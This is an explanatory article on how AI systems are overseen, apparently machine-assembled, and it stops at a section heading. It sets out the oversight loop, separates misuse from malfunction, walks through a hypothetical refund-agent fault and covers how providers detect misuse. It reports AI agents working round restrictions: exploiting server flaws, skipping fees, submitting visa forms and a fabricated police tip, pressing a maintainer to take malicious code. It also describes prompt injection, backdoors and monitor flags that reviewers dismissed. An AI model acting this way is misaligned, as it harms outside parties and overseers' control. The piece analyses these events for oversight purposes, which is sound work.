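# Process failures in overseeing AI systems

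## How an AI system is overseen

AI oversight means keeping an artificial intelligence system within the limits people set for it. People decide what the system may do, watch what it does, and step in when it goes wrong. This work begins before a company releases the system and continues for as long as anyone uses it. An organisation or state governs an AI system through a control programme, which consists of rules, tools, staff and procedures. The programme includes a human-supervised control layer, in which a person must review, approve or stop what the system does.

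Testing an AI system before release is not enough. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons. Developers run most of these tests in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use. The same input can also produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently outside tests. The experts at NIST's 2025 workshops agreed that systems need monitoring after release, but the field still lacks settled methods and even a common vocabulary.

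The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might edit files, buy things or hand work to other agents. Many agents run on a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads a system's activity and raises an alert when it finds signs of trouble. An isolated test environment, or sandbox, restricts what a system can reach, for example by cutting off the internet, so that staff can test it with less risk. A transcript is the stored record of what an agent received, what it wrote and which tools it used during a session.

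### The seven steps

Published descriptions divide the oversight process into different steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then watch the effect. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. These practices have five phases (preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A seven-step loop covers both versions and separates jobs that different people often do.

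| Step | The work | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Define the task, restrict tools and data, choose which actions need approval | The developer for the model, the deploying business for the task, the regulator for the legal minimum |
| Observe | Keep records of what the system does | The developer and the business, each for its own systems |
| Detect | Notice that something in the records, or in the world, is wrong | Staff with automated monitors, users who complain, outside evaluators |
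| Decide | Judge the cause and the seriousness, and choose a response | A manager with authority at the business or the developer |
| Intervene | Block an action, withdraw a tool, shut the system down | The business for its own agent, the developer for the model |
| Repair | Remove the cause and put right the damage | Whoever owns the faulty part, and the business towards its customers |
| Learn | Change the tests, limits and training, and warn others | All of them, with regulators and evaluators carrying lessons between firms |

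The right-hand column describes common practice, and much of it is unsettled. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops asked who should do the monitoring, who is responsible for fixing the problems it finds, and who has the power to act on them. Courts have begun to address the narrower question of who is liable for what a chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a bereaved passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had promised a nonexistent discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). So a business that uses an agent to deal with customers may have to answer for what the agent tells them, whoever built the model.

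### One fault, from start to finish

In a hypothetical example of these steps, an online shop that sells kitchen goods uses an AI agent to run its customer-service page. The agent runs on a frontier model that the shop rents from a developer, and it can read orders, answer questions and issue refunds.

Before launch, the shop sets two limits. The agent may refund only goods that the warehouse has received back, and a member of staff must approve any refund above £150. Engineers build the £150 threshold into the payment software, so the agent cannot bypass it, but the rule about returned goods exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. Such limits are standard advice. Singapore's government recommends that businesses restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define the points at which a human must approve its actions, according to *Singapore Launches New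 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry, MDDI.

The next step is observation. The payment system logs every refund, the warehouse logs every parcel, and the developer's servers hold the transcripts. These records can conflict. For example, the agent may tell a customer that it has refunded the one item she sent back, while the payment log shows a refund for the whole order. A Delta passenger described a similar mismatch in August 2026, according to View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*. She wanted to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The airline's AI assistant told her that the return was still booked, but the refund record listed both flights. The source is a travel blog relaying one customer's complaint, and its explanation of the fault is a guess. Still, the mismatch shows why a transcript alone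 is weak evidence of what an agent did. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of a security company advises businesses to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and check it against logs that the agent cannot alter.

Nobody at the shop notices the wrong refunds for nine days. Customers who receive too much money seldom complain. Every wrong refund is also below £150, so none reaches the member of staff who approves the large ones. On the tenth morning, a bookkeeper compares refunds with warehouse receipts and finds they don't match. The detection delay is the time between an event and the responsible organisation noticing it. At 12 wrong refunds a day and an average overpayment of £40, this delay has cost the shop £4,320.

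The bookkeeper has no authority to switch anything off, so she takes her figures to the customer-service manager, who has to interpret them. Customers may be cheating the agent, which would be misuse, or the agent may be acting against the shop's intentions without anyone trying to make it do so, which would be a malfunction. Looking for an intruder would not help. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that participants in another NIST workshop made the general point that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions. The manager also has to weigh a loss of £480 a day against the longer queues customers will face without the agent.

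He intervenes by withdrawing the agent's refund tool. The agent continues to answer questions, and staff pay refunds by hand. This stops the losses at once, but it doesn't fix the fault or recover the money already lost.

Repair takes longer. The engineers discover that the refund tool accepts only an order number and refunds the whole order. They rebuild it to accept single items, and they make the payment software check the warehouse record before paying. The instructions already required this check, but no software enforced it. The engineers rerun the 108 failed cases in an isolated test environment, and the manager decides whether to ask customers for the money back. If the fault had been in the model, the shop would have needed the developer to fix it. The October practices advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent, according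 to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new official term for AI).

Finally, if the shop learns from the episode, it adds partial returns to its pre-launch tests and sets up an automated monitor to do the bookkeeper's comparison every day. It also tells the developer, who can warn other businesses with similar tools. The next round of the loop then starts with better limits.

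### Control and oversight

"Oversight" can mean any part of this loop, both in ordinary speech and in much regulation. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish it from control. They define control as operational measures, technical or human, that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight is work done after the fact, or as part of management and policy, to detect failures, remedy them or give people a reason to prevent the next one. They want the distinction because rules such as the European Union's AI Act call for human oversight without making clear what would count. A company could satisfy loose wording with a monthly review that has no power to stop anything.

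In the shop, the £150 threshold and the approval needed for larger refunds are forms of control. The bookkeeper's comparison is what Manheim and Homewood call passive oversight, because no one follows the system as it runs. In active oversight, someone watches the system and can step in. Passive oversight can still prevent harm if, for example, an alarm for unusual activity brings someone in early enough to act. Manheim and Homewood also count red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weak points, as oversight rather than control, because finding a weakness doesn't prevent harm until someone adds a control.

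A company can leave more to after-the-fact work when the damage can be undone. Banks stop some fraud as it happens and catch some of it later, in time to reverse the payment. The shop can also recover refunds, though less easily. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, nobody can reverse it, so the company has to rely on control to prevent the mistake. But setting limits in advance requires knowing the system and the situations it will meet. Engineers have to set a fuel-injection pump's limits this way because it runs too fast for a person to supervise, and they know enough about the pump and its conditions to do so, but nobody can list all the situations that a general-purpose agent will meet.

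The distinction between control and oversight depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with human inspectors at the end. The inspectors perform oversight if they and the line are separate systems, but they are a control if the whole factory is one system. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, provided that management states it and explains how the arrangement is supposed to work. Gaube and colleagues use the terms differently. They call human oversight a "control and safety layer" and include in it a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report before it can hurt a patient, a developer who watches for declining accuracy across many scans, and a compliance officer who can demand that the developer retrain the model. Readers who see "human oversight" in a law or company policy therefore have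 to check who can act and when.

Most control programmes need software and later checks as well as human approval, because people cannot approve everything. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work "becomes impractical at scale". A business therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval. Japan's AI Safety Institute assumes that incidents are inevitable and asks organisations in its guidance to strengthen the measures that limit damage as well as those that prevent it. Even where a person does approve each action, the approval may be a formality. Manheim and Homewood warn of jobs in which people simply agree to a computer's decisions, adding only the appearance of human judgement.

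### Process failure and bad outcome

A process failure is a breakdown in setting limits, observing, detecting, deciding, correcting or learning, whether or not harm follows. For example, in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went outside the exercise and took unauthorised actions against real projects and people. One agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review.

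The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the agents' full capabilities, so the figure is weak evidence about products on sale. This was still a process failure, because the limits on the exercise did not hold. In that run, the last barrier was a volunteer or employee elsewhere who had no part in the institute's control programme and whose good judgement the institute could not have counted on.

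The October practices fit this way of thinking. They define a control incident as significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits, whether or not they cause harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It would be a near miss if a technician found an open internet connection on a test machine and closed it before any agent had used it, but the July runs went further than that.

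Harm can also occur when no step of the process has failed. Suppose the kitchen shop has made all its repairs and has accepted, after testing, that perhaps one refund decision in 10,000 will be wrong. A customer returns a mixer, but the parcel's label tears in transit, so the warehouse can't match the parcel to an order. The agent follows its rules and refuses the refund. The customer, who was counting on the money, overdraws his account and pays a bank charge. Within an hour of his complaint, a member of staff finds the mixer, pays him the refund and the bank charge, and adds torn labels to the list of test cases.

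Manheim and Homewood would also call the torn label a failure, because they count real-world harm, or a breach of governance or ethical standards, as enough. Their usage suits someone asking whether a system is safe to use, but harm is a poor guide for judging the people and procedures around it. The shop received no complaints during the nine days of overpayments, and it would have received none if the bookkeeper had never looked. Manheim and Homewood also point out that companies have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to search for them very hard.

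## Misuse, malfunction and uninstructed action

The kitchen shop's manager had to decide whether the wrong refunds came from misuse or malfunction. Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses an AI system in a harmful or forbidden way. A malfunction is behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that nobody deliberately caused. The shop's fault turned out to be a malfunction. An uninstructed action is a malfunction in which an AI agent does something that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. For example, an agent that books a delivery for the wrong day has malfunctioned while doing its job. If it cancels another customer's delivery to free up a slot without being told to, it has taken an uninstructed action.

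The label affects who has to act, what they examine and how they repair the fault. In the shop, the differences might look like this:

| Event | Who has to act | What they examine | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer deceives the agent into paying for goods he kept (misuse) | The fraud team, perhaps the police | The customer's account and earlier claims | Close the account, recover the money, add a check |
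| The agent misreads a receipt (malfunction) | The engineers who own the faulty part | Inputs, outputs and software | Fix the part and test it again |
| The agent cancels orders that nobody asked it to cancel (uninstructed action) | The shop, and the developer if the cause lies in the model | The whole transcript, the instructions and the agent's permissions | Remove permissions, rewrite instructions, retrain the model |

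When an incident is mislabeled, the wrong people end up working on it. If the manager had blamed customers, he might have blocked honest people's accounts while the agent kept overpaying.

AI companies and governments divide their work along similar lines. A risk report from Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, covered threats that come largely from a model's own actions and left out those in which people's harmful intentions are central. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on an AI system's security and harm from "misuse or malfunction". That grouping suits a security team that needs to know whether someone has broken into the system. It is less useful to whoever has to fix the problem, because a dishonest user and a faulty model need different responses. NIST is considering the same split for its revised incident guide, though MeriTalk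 described the part on misuse and malfunction as only a possibility.

### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined a narrower kind of event, the control incident, as part of their ten voluntary practices. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight, and they can be "explicit or implicit". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, according to The Vanguard USA. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

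NIST's May proposal described its second category as a kind of harm. The October definition does not require harm, so it covers failures before they cause any. It also covers more than computer security. National Law Review lists examples from the agencies, including moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders, making unauthorised payments and exploiting a weakness that a person left by mistake. Under that last example, a website owner's carelessness does not excuse the agent.

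The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. One event can be both. If an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another firm's server, its developer has a control incident and the other firm has a cybersecurity incident. This overlap is common. The security-company co-founder who wrote in TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and about half of those events reached an outside party. He advises affected outside firms to report such an event as an intrusion, whatever the developer calls it.

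### Planted instructions and unknown intent

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a website, email or document that an agent will later read. If the agent obeys them, it may harm its user without the user knowing. Anthropic compared this to phishing emails in a post quoted in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025). An attacker can also tamper with the model itself and leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. The agencies treat actions that result from either method as instructed, so these actions alone do not count as a control incident.

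This exclusion makes sense because the agencies want to know whether an agent departed from its task on its own. An agent that obeys an attacker has a different weakness, trusting the wrong source, and security staff have a human adversary to look for. Counting the two together would also make the figures hard to interpret, because a rise in control incidents could mean either more attackers or less reliable agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, expects a body of reports to help the government separate new kinds of failure from those that existing cybersecurity practice can handle. The reports can only help with this if their categories don't overlap.

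The TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot. Its author's company sells security services to potential victims, so he has an interest in wider coverage. But a firm whose data has leaked suffers the same loss whether or not someone planted an instruction.

A more practical objection is that responders often have to act before they know anyone's intent. Industrial plant engineers have faced this problem for years. Attacks, accidents and failures "can look very much alike", according to Control Global's *Control system cyber incident hunting*. With AI, ordinary security monitoring may also miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an event because the system can respond differently the next time, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported from the May workshop. Japan AISI warns that staff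 who cannot see why a system acted may not understand how far the problem extends and may shut down far more than they need to.

If a company's agent emails a client list to an unknown address, staff should cut off its email at once, whatever the cause. The cause matters when they decide which other agents to check. If the agent followed instructions planted in a document, they need to find every other agent that has read that document. If it acted uninstructed, they need to check other agents that run on the same model with similar permissions. They have to do both until they know which of these happened.

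The objection is therefore a strong argument against waiting for a label before acting, but a weaker one against the definition, which investigators can apply afterwards if they have kept the records. An early guess of "accident" could still make people relax. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* criticises people in insurance and medical devices who assume that unintentional incidents are not real cyber incidents. Its counterexamples include the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which a faulty flight-control system acted on wrong sensor data.

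### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

A week before the agencies published their definitions, Anthropic disclosed events that tested those definitions. According to the company's 9 October report, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), its staff began reviewing transcripts in July 2026, starting with cybersecurity tests and then widening the search to many other cases in which Claude could have reached the internet. They found that Claude models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms on real websites, bypassed access tokens or fees, and used shortened web addresses to avoid other limits.

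Anthropic classed most of this behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). In one test, a model encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculations. Some cases came from ordinary work inside the company. In one, a model helping a researcher queried a state agency's database without paying the fee, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

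The State Department confirmed that Anthropic's AI submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the department's website. The department did not process them because all 20 were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* also gives 2026.

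Anthropic's report does not name the agencies, so it is hard to match the applications to a particular test. Two of the cases described by Search Engine Journal could fit. In one, an unreleased research model was given a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In the other, staff told the released model Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. Hoefer attributes all 20 applications to the practice-form case.

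On 18 July 2026, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a form on a Philadelphia police site. It was running a test in which it had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it might have information, and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact boxes blank.

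The site's spam filter caught the AI model's fake murder tip, and it never reached the Philadelphia police's Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

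Anthropic described the actions as unintended and their real-world impact as minimal. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally implies intent to deceive, which would make this misuse. Nobody has produced evidence that any person at Anthropic wanted false applications or a false tip, and the company interprets the transcript as showing the model producing example content rather than trying to mislead. On the evidence so far, both events were malfunctions, although Anthropic is the party with the most to lose and says further analysis could change its interpretation.

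### Model, instructions or test design

In the practice-form case, the test design and the model were both at fault. The test depended on a practice page that could fail, and it did not block access to the real site. The model also continued after its task became impossible, when a careful employee would have stopped and asked. The instructions seem less important, although Anthropic notes that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

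If the applications came from Haiku 4.5 instead, the instruction was clear and the model misjudged where the last step was. That would be a clumsy mistake, not an attempt to get round an obstacle, so training a model to be less persistent might not prevent it. The test design was still at fault, because one wrong click could reach a live government service.

The murder tip is harder to classify. The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic has admitted that the instructions were imprecise, according to Volný's Czech report *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* that the model treated the list of forbidden actions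 as complete. A human worker given the same list would have known not to invent an eyewitness account.

That puts some of the fault on the model and some on the instructions, but the test design seems the most serious problem. Staff chose to run the test on random live pages, so they could not know which forms the model would encounter, and nothing checked its entries before they were submitted. Volný points out that Google's design for browsing agents requires the user to confirm before the agent sends a message or form. A similar check would have stopped the tip even with the same model and the same incomplete list.

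Anthropic's repairs are consistent with faults in several places. It shut down the testing process that had produced the tip, added a validation step for future tests and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations. It is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. By contrast, it had described its more serious July incidents as mainly a failure of operations and containment, according to Android Authority. Repairs are only indirect evidence of causes, since a company may choose the quickest changes. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, said the disclosures did not go far enough and asked Anthropic to investigate the causes more deeply, according to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, citing the Washington Post.

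The practice-form case fits the federal definition fairly easily. The operator had limited the task to a practice copy, and the model used the real site without being told to. Hoefer also thinks it looks like a control incident. The tip is harder to classify, because Anthropic could say that it had told the model to carry out tasks on web pages, and that filling in a form is such a task. But if a general instruction covered everything an agent does under it, an agent with a broad task could hardly ever act uninstructed. It makes more sense to say the instruction covered only what the operator could reasonably have wanted. The model then broke an implicit limit against sending invented evidence to the police, and the definition includes implicit limits.

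Neither event was a near miss, even though neither did much damage, because the forms reached real government websites.

### Two harder cases

Users sometimes jailbreak a model, meaning they trick it into doing something its developer has forbidden. Suppose a swindler deceives a chatbot into writing a convincing fake bank letter and uses it to rob a pensioner. This is misuse, because a person intended the harm. The model also failed to refuse when it should have, but by the definitions used here that is not a malfunction, because the swindler sought that failure. Hoefer likewise separates jailbreaks from cases in which an agent crosses a boundary unprompted.

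The swindler is responsible for the misuse, but closing his account doesn't stop the next person from trying the same trick, so the developer also has to strengthen the model's safeguards. A single session can include both misuse and uninstructed action. If a user asks an agent to find a former partner's home address, which the service forbids, the search is misuse. If the agent then writes to the partner's employer without being asked, the message is an uninstructed action. Investigators therefore do better to label each action separately than to give the whole session one label.

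A system can also do what its operator told it and still cause harm. Suppose the kitchen shop's manager tells the agent to close every refund request more than 30 days old. The agent does so, and 40 customers lose money because the warehouse was slow to log their parcels. Nobody intended harm, so this was not misuse. Whether it was a malfunction depends on what "intended" means, because the manager intended to close old requests but not to cheat anyone. If the agent is judged by his wider purpose, he can blame it for almost any bad order he gives, but if it is judged only by his words, an agent that obeys an instruction in an absurd way is working correctly.

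Lior's comparison with a human worker helps classify these cases. The test is whether a competent employee with the same instruction and information would have stopped to check. An employee would probably have closed the old requests too, so the fault lies with the manager's order. This is a process failure in setting limits, and it falls outside the federal definition because the operator instructed the action. An employee would not have sent the murder tip, so sending it remains a malfunction despite the gap in the instructions.

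Investigators can distinguish misuse from malfunction fairly well once they know what the people involved wanted. The distinction between target and source is also useful, although not every event falls on one side. Distinguishing an uninstructed action from a badly instructed one is much harder, because no operator can write down every limit. Someone has to judge what the instructions implied, and there may be many such judgements. Lior calculates that if agents carry out a million tasks a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks will happen about 100 times a day. She recommends telling agents what they may do, rather than only what they may not. Any action not on the permitted list is then plainly uninstructed, and software can block much of it. However, the agent can do only what someone thought of in advance, and businesses often want an agent for tasks that nobody has listed.

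## How failures are detected

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can decide whether it was misuse or malfunction. People who misuse a model usually try to hide it, so the company that runs the model has to find them among millions of honest customers. A malfunctioning agent may leave a full record of what it did in its transcript, but the transcript only helps if someone reads it.

### How a provider looks for misuse

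The company that runs a model and sells access to it holds the transcripts and is often the first able to notice misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts. They use what they learn to improve the safeguards, and share some of it with governments and other companies.

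Providers search for misuse mostly with classifiers, because no team of people could read every conversation. A classifier is an automated monitor that scores a conversation for signs of forbidden use and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The provider chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. Some classifiers block an answer immediately, and others mark the conversation for later review. Google combines classifiers with protections built into its Gemini models, and disables the accounts of people who abuse the models.

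A single conversation often doesn't provide enough evidence to detect misuse. A request to fix a few lines of networking code looks much the same whether the program is a payroll tool or a virus. In 2025 OpenAI found that a Russian-speaking group had used many short-lived accounts to develop malware, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025). Investigators therefore try to link related accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, mostly during office hours in mainland China, and drafted emails in the name of the same consulting company.

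Grouping conversations by user also makes up for some of a classifier's misses. Suppose a classifier catches only half of the conversations in which people plan a fraud, and one person has five such conversations. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Once the classifier has flagged one, an investigator can read the other four if they can be linked to the same person. The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because wording that gets past a classifier once will probably do so again.

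People then have to interpret what the software has found. Occasionally this is easy, as when a few workers in a Cambodian romance scam told ChatGPT what they did, one example being a request for tax advice that gave the user's occupation as "scammer". More often investigators have to combine indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic linked it to the Russian state through an operator's language, methods and choice of targets. A separate Microsoft report from July 2026, on the technique the group used against hotel guests, gives the account some outside support.

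Outsiders can also see parts of a scheme that the provider cannot. In another scam, fraudsters posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and offered to recover money that people had already lost to other scams. OpenAI held the messages that the fraudsters had drafted with ChatGPT. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings, and they were better placed to hear from the people who received the messages.

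### Cases from the threat reports

Providers publish some of their investigations in threat reports. These reports tend to give more detail about what the misusers did than about how they were first detected, perhaps because disclosing that would help others avoid detection. The published cases are also a poor guide to how common misuse is, because they are selected. Anthropic, for example, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

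Detecting misuse can depend on the user's carelessness. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* that the user had been treating ChatGPT like a diary. The entries described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

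OpenAI's investigators checked these claims against the public internet. They found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms from late October, though hardly anyone had engaged with the posts. They also found older activity that matched the user's descriptions, including false rumours of a dissident's death that had circulated in 2023, so parts of the effort had been running for at least two years when OpenAI published its findings in February 2026. For much of the rest, OpenAI has only the user's account. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but the campaign went ahead anyway, and OpenAI learned this only because the user returned.

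In August 2026, while investigating AI-written social media posts, OpenAI found that they promoted the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an Israeli think tank, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI traced the accounts behind the posts to Russia. It sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of real academics' work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*.

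The website was registered in February 2025, and OpenAI banned the accounts on 25 August 2026. The operation may have run for as long as 18 months, although the website's age doesn't show when its owners began using ChatGPT. The ban had a limited effect because the operators had not used OpenAI's models to write the articles. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the website continued to publish. The institute itself disputes press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

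Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented bylines, and about a dozen real news outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved or who ultimately ran them. The operators of a Russian campaign in Latin America listed their successes in internal reports, but OpenAI could not confirm all of them. It found that the operators had asked ChatGPT to suggest events they could falsely take credit for. Misusers' own conversations are often the best evidence investigators have, but they may contain false claims meant for the misusers' superiors.

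Criminals may also use somebody else's account. An API key is a code that lets a company's software use a model, with the usage billed to the company. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole such keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests reached the provider under an honest customer's name.

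Google can also look for misuse from the victim's side, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations, activity in Gemini and the group's own research. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found a program that exploits a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the program widely, and Google believed the attacker had developed it with AI. Google says only that finding it early "may have prevented" the attack, so both the role of AI and how much harm was averted are uncertain.

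### What providers cannot see

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine, the model's developer has no transcripts to search and no account to ban. The Chinese user's status reports mentioned locally run copies of two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, and the posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. If the user had also done the paperwork on a local model, OpenAI would probably have seen only the one refused request.

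Misusers can also split their work between providers, and by late 2025 they were increasingly doing so, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). For example, a probable Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' models. Each provider then sees only a fragment of the work, which may look harmless. Sharing information helps, but only after someone suspects misuse.

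The provider also seldom sees what happens after the conversation. OpenAI thinks the Cambodian romance scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but most of its evidence is what the scammers typed, and it could not verify the amounts.

Gaps in detection make totals hard to interpret. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. A higher number the next year could result from more misuse, better detection or a new policy on whom to ban.

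### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is hard to find even in conversations the provider can see, because most customers are honest. When a very small share of activity is misuse or malfunction (a low base rate), even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are misuse. Its classifier catches 95% of the misuse, or 950 conversations. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 harmless conversations, or 99,999. Of the 100,949 conversations flagged, 950 (0.94%) are misuse.

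Someone has to read the conversations that the classifier flags. If a reviewer can check 200 a day, checking all of the roughly 101,000 flagged conversations takes about 505 reviewer-days. The provider could skip the review and ban everyone whom the classifier flags, but it would then ban users over about 105 innocent conversations for every guilty one.

A second filter, such as a slower and more expensive model that reads only what the classifier has flagged, can reduce the number of flags left for reviewers. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, the work falls to about 14 reviewer-days.

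| | Classifier alone | With the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 950 | 855 |
| False flags | 99,999 | about 2,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 30% |
| Reviewer-days at 200 a day | 505 | 14 |
| Cases of misuse missed | 50 | 145 |

The drawback is that the second filter discards 95 extra cases. This tradeoff is worthwhile for junk advertising, but it may be a terrible one for people seeking help with a biological weapon. A provider might therefore send every flag of that kind straight to a human reviewer and use the second filter for the rest.

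Raising the first stage's catch rate from 95% to 99% would find another 40 cases but would barely change the number of flags reviewers have to check. Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce that number to about 10,950, or 55 reviewer-days of work. The base rate of misuse matters even more: if 1 conversation in 1,000 were misuse, almost half of the original classifier's flags would be correct.

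All of this assumes the provider knows how good its classifier is. The provider can measure false alarms by reading the flagged cases, but missed cases are harder to count because the classifier didn't flag them.

A reviewer who finds that 99 flags in 100 are wrong may also get used to dismissing them. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks, some of which are faulty and reward cheating. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false, and the tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. When Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems and put those back only after fixing them. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss.

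### Anthropic's search of July 2026

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a developer testing its own model may miss malfunctions even when it has all the transcripts and nobody is trying to disguise the activity. Both conditions ought to help with detection.

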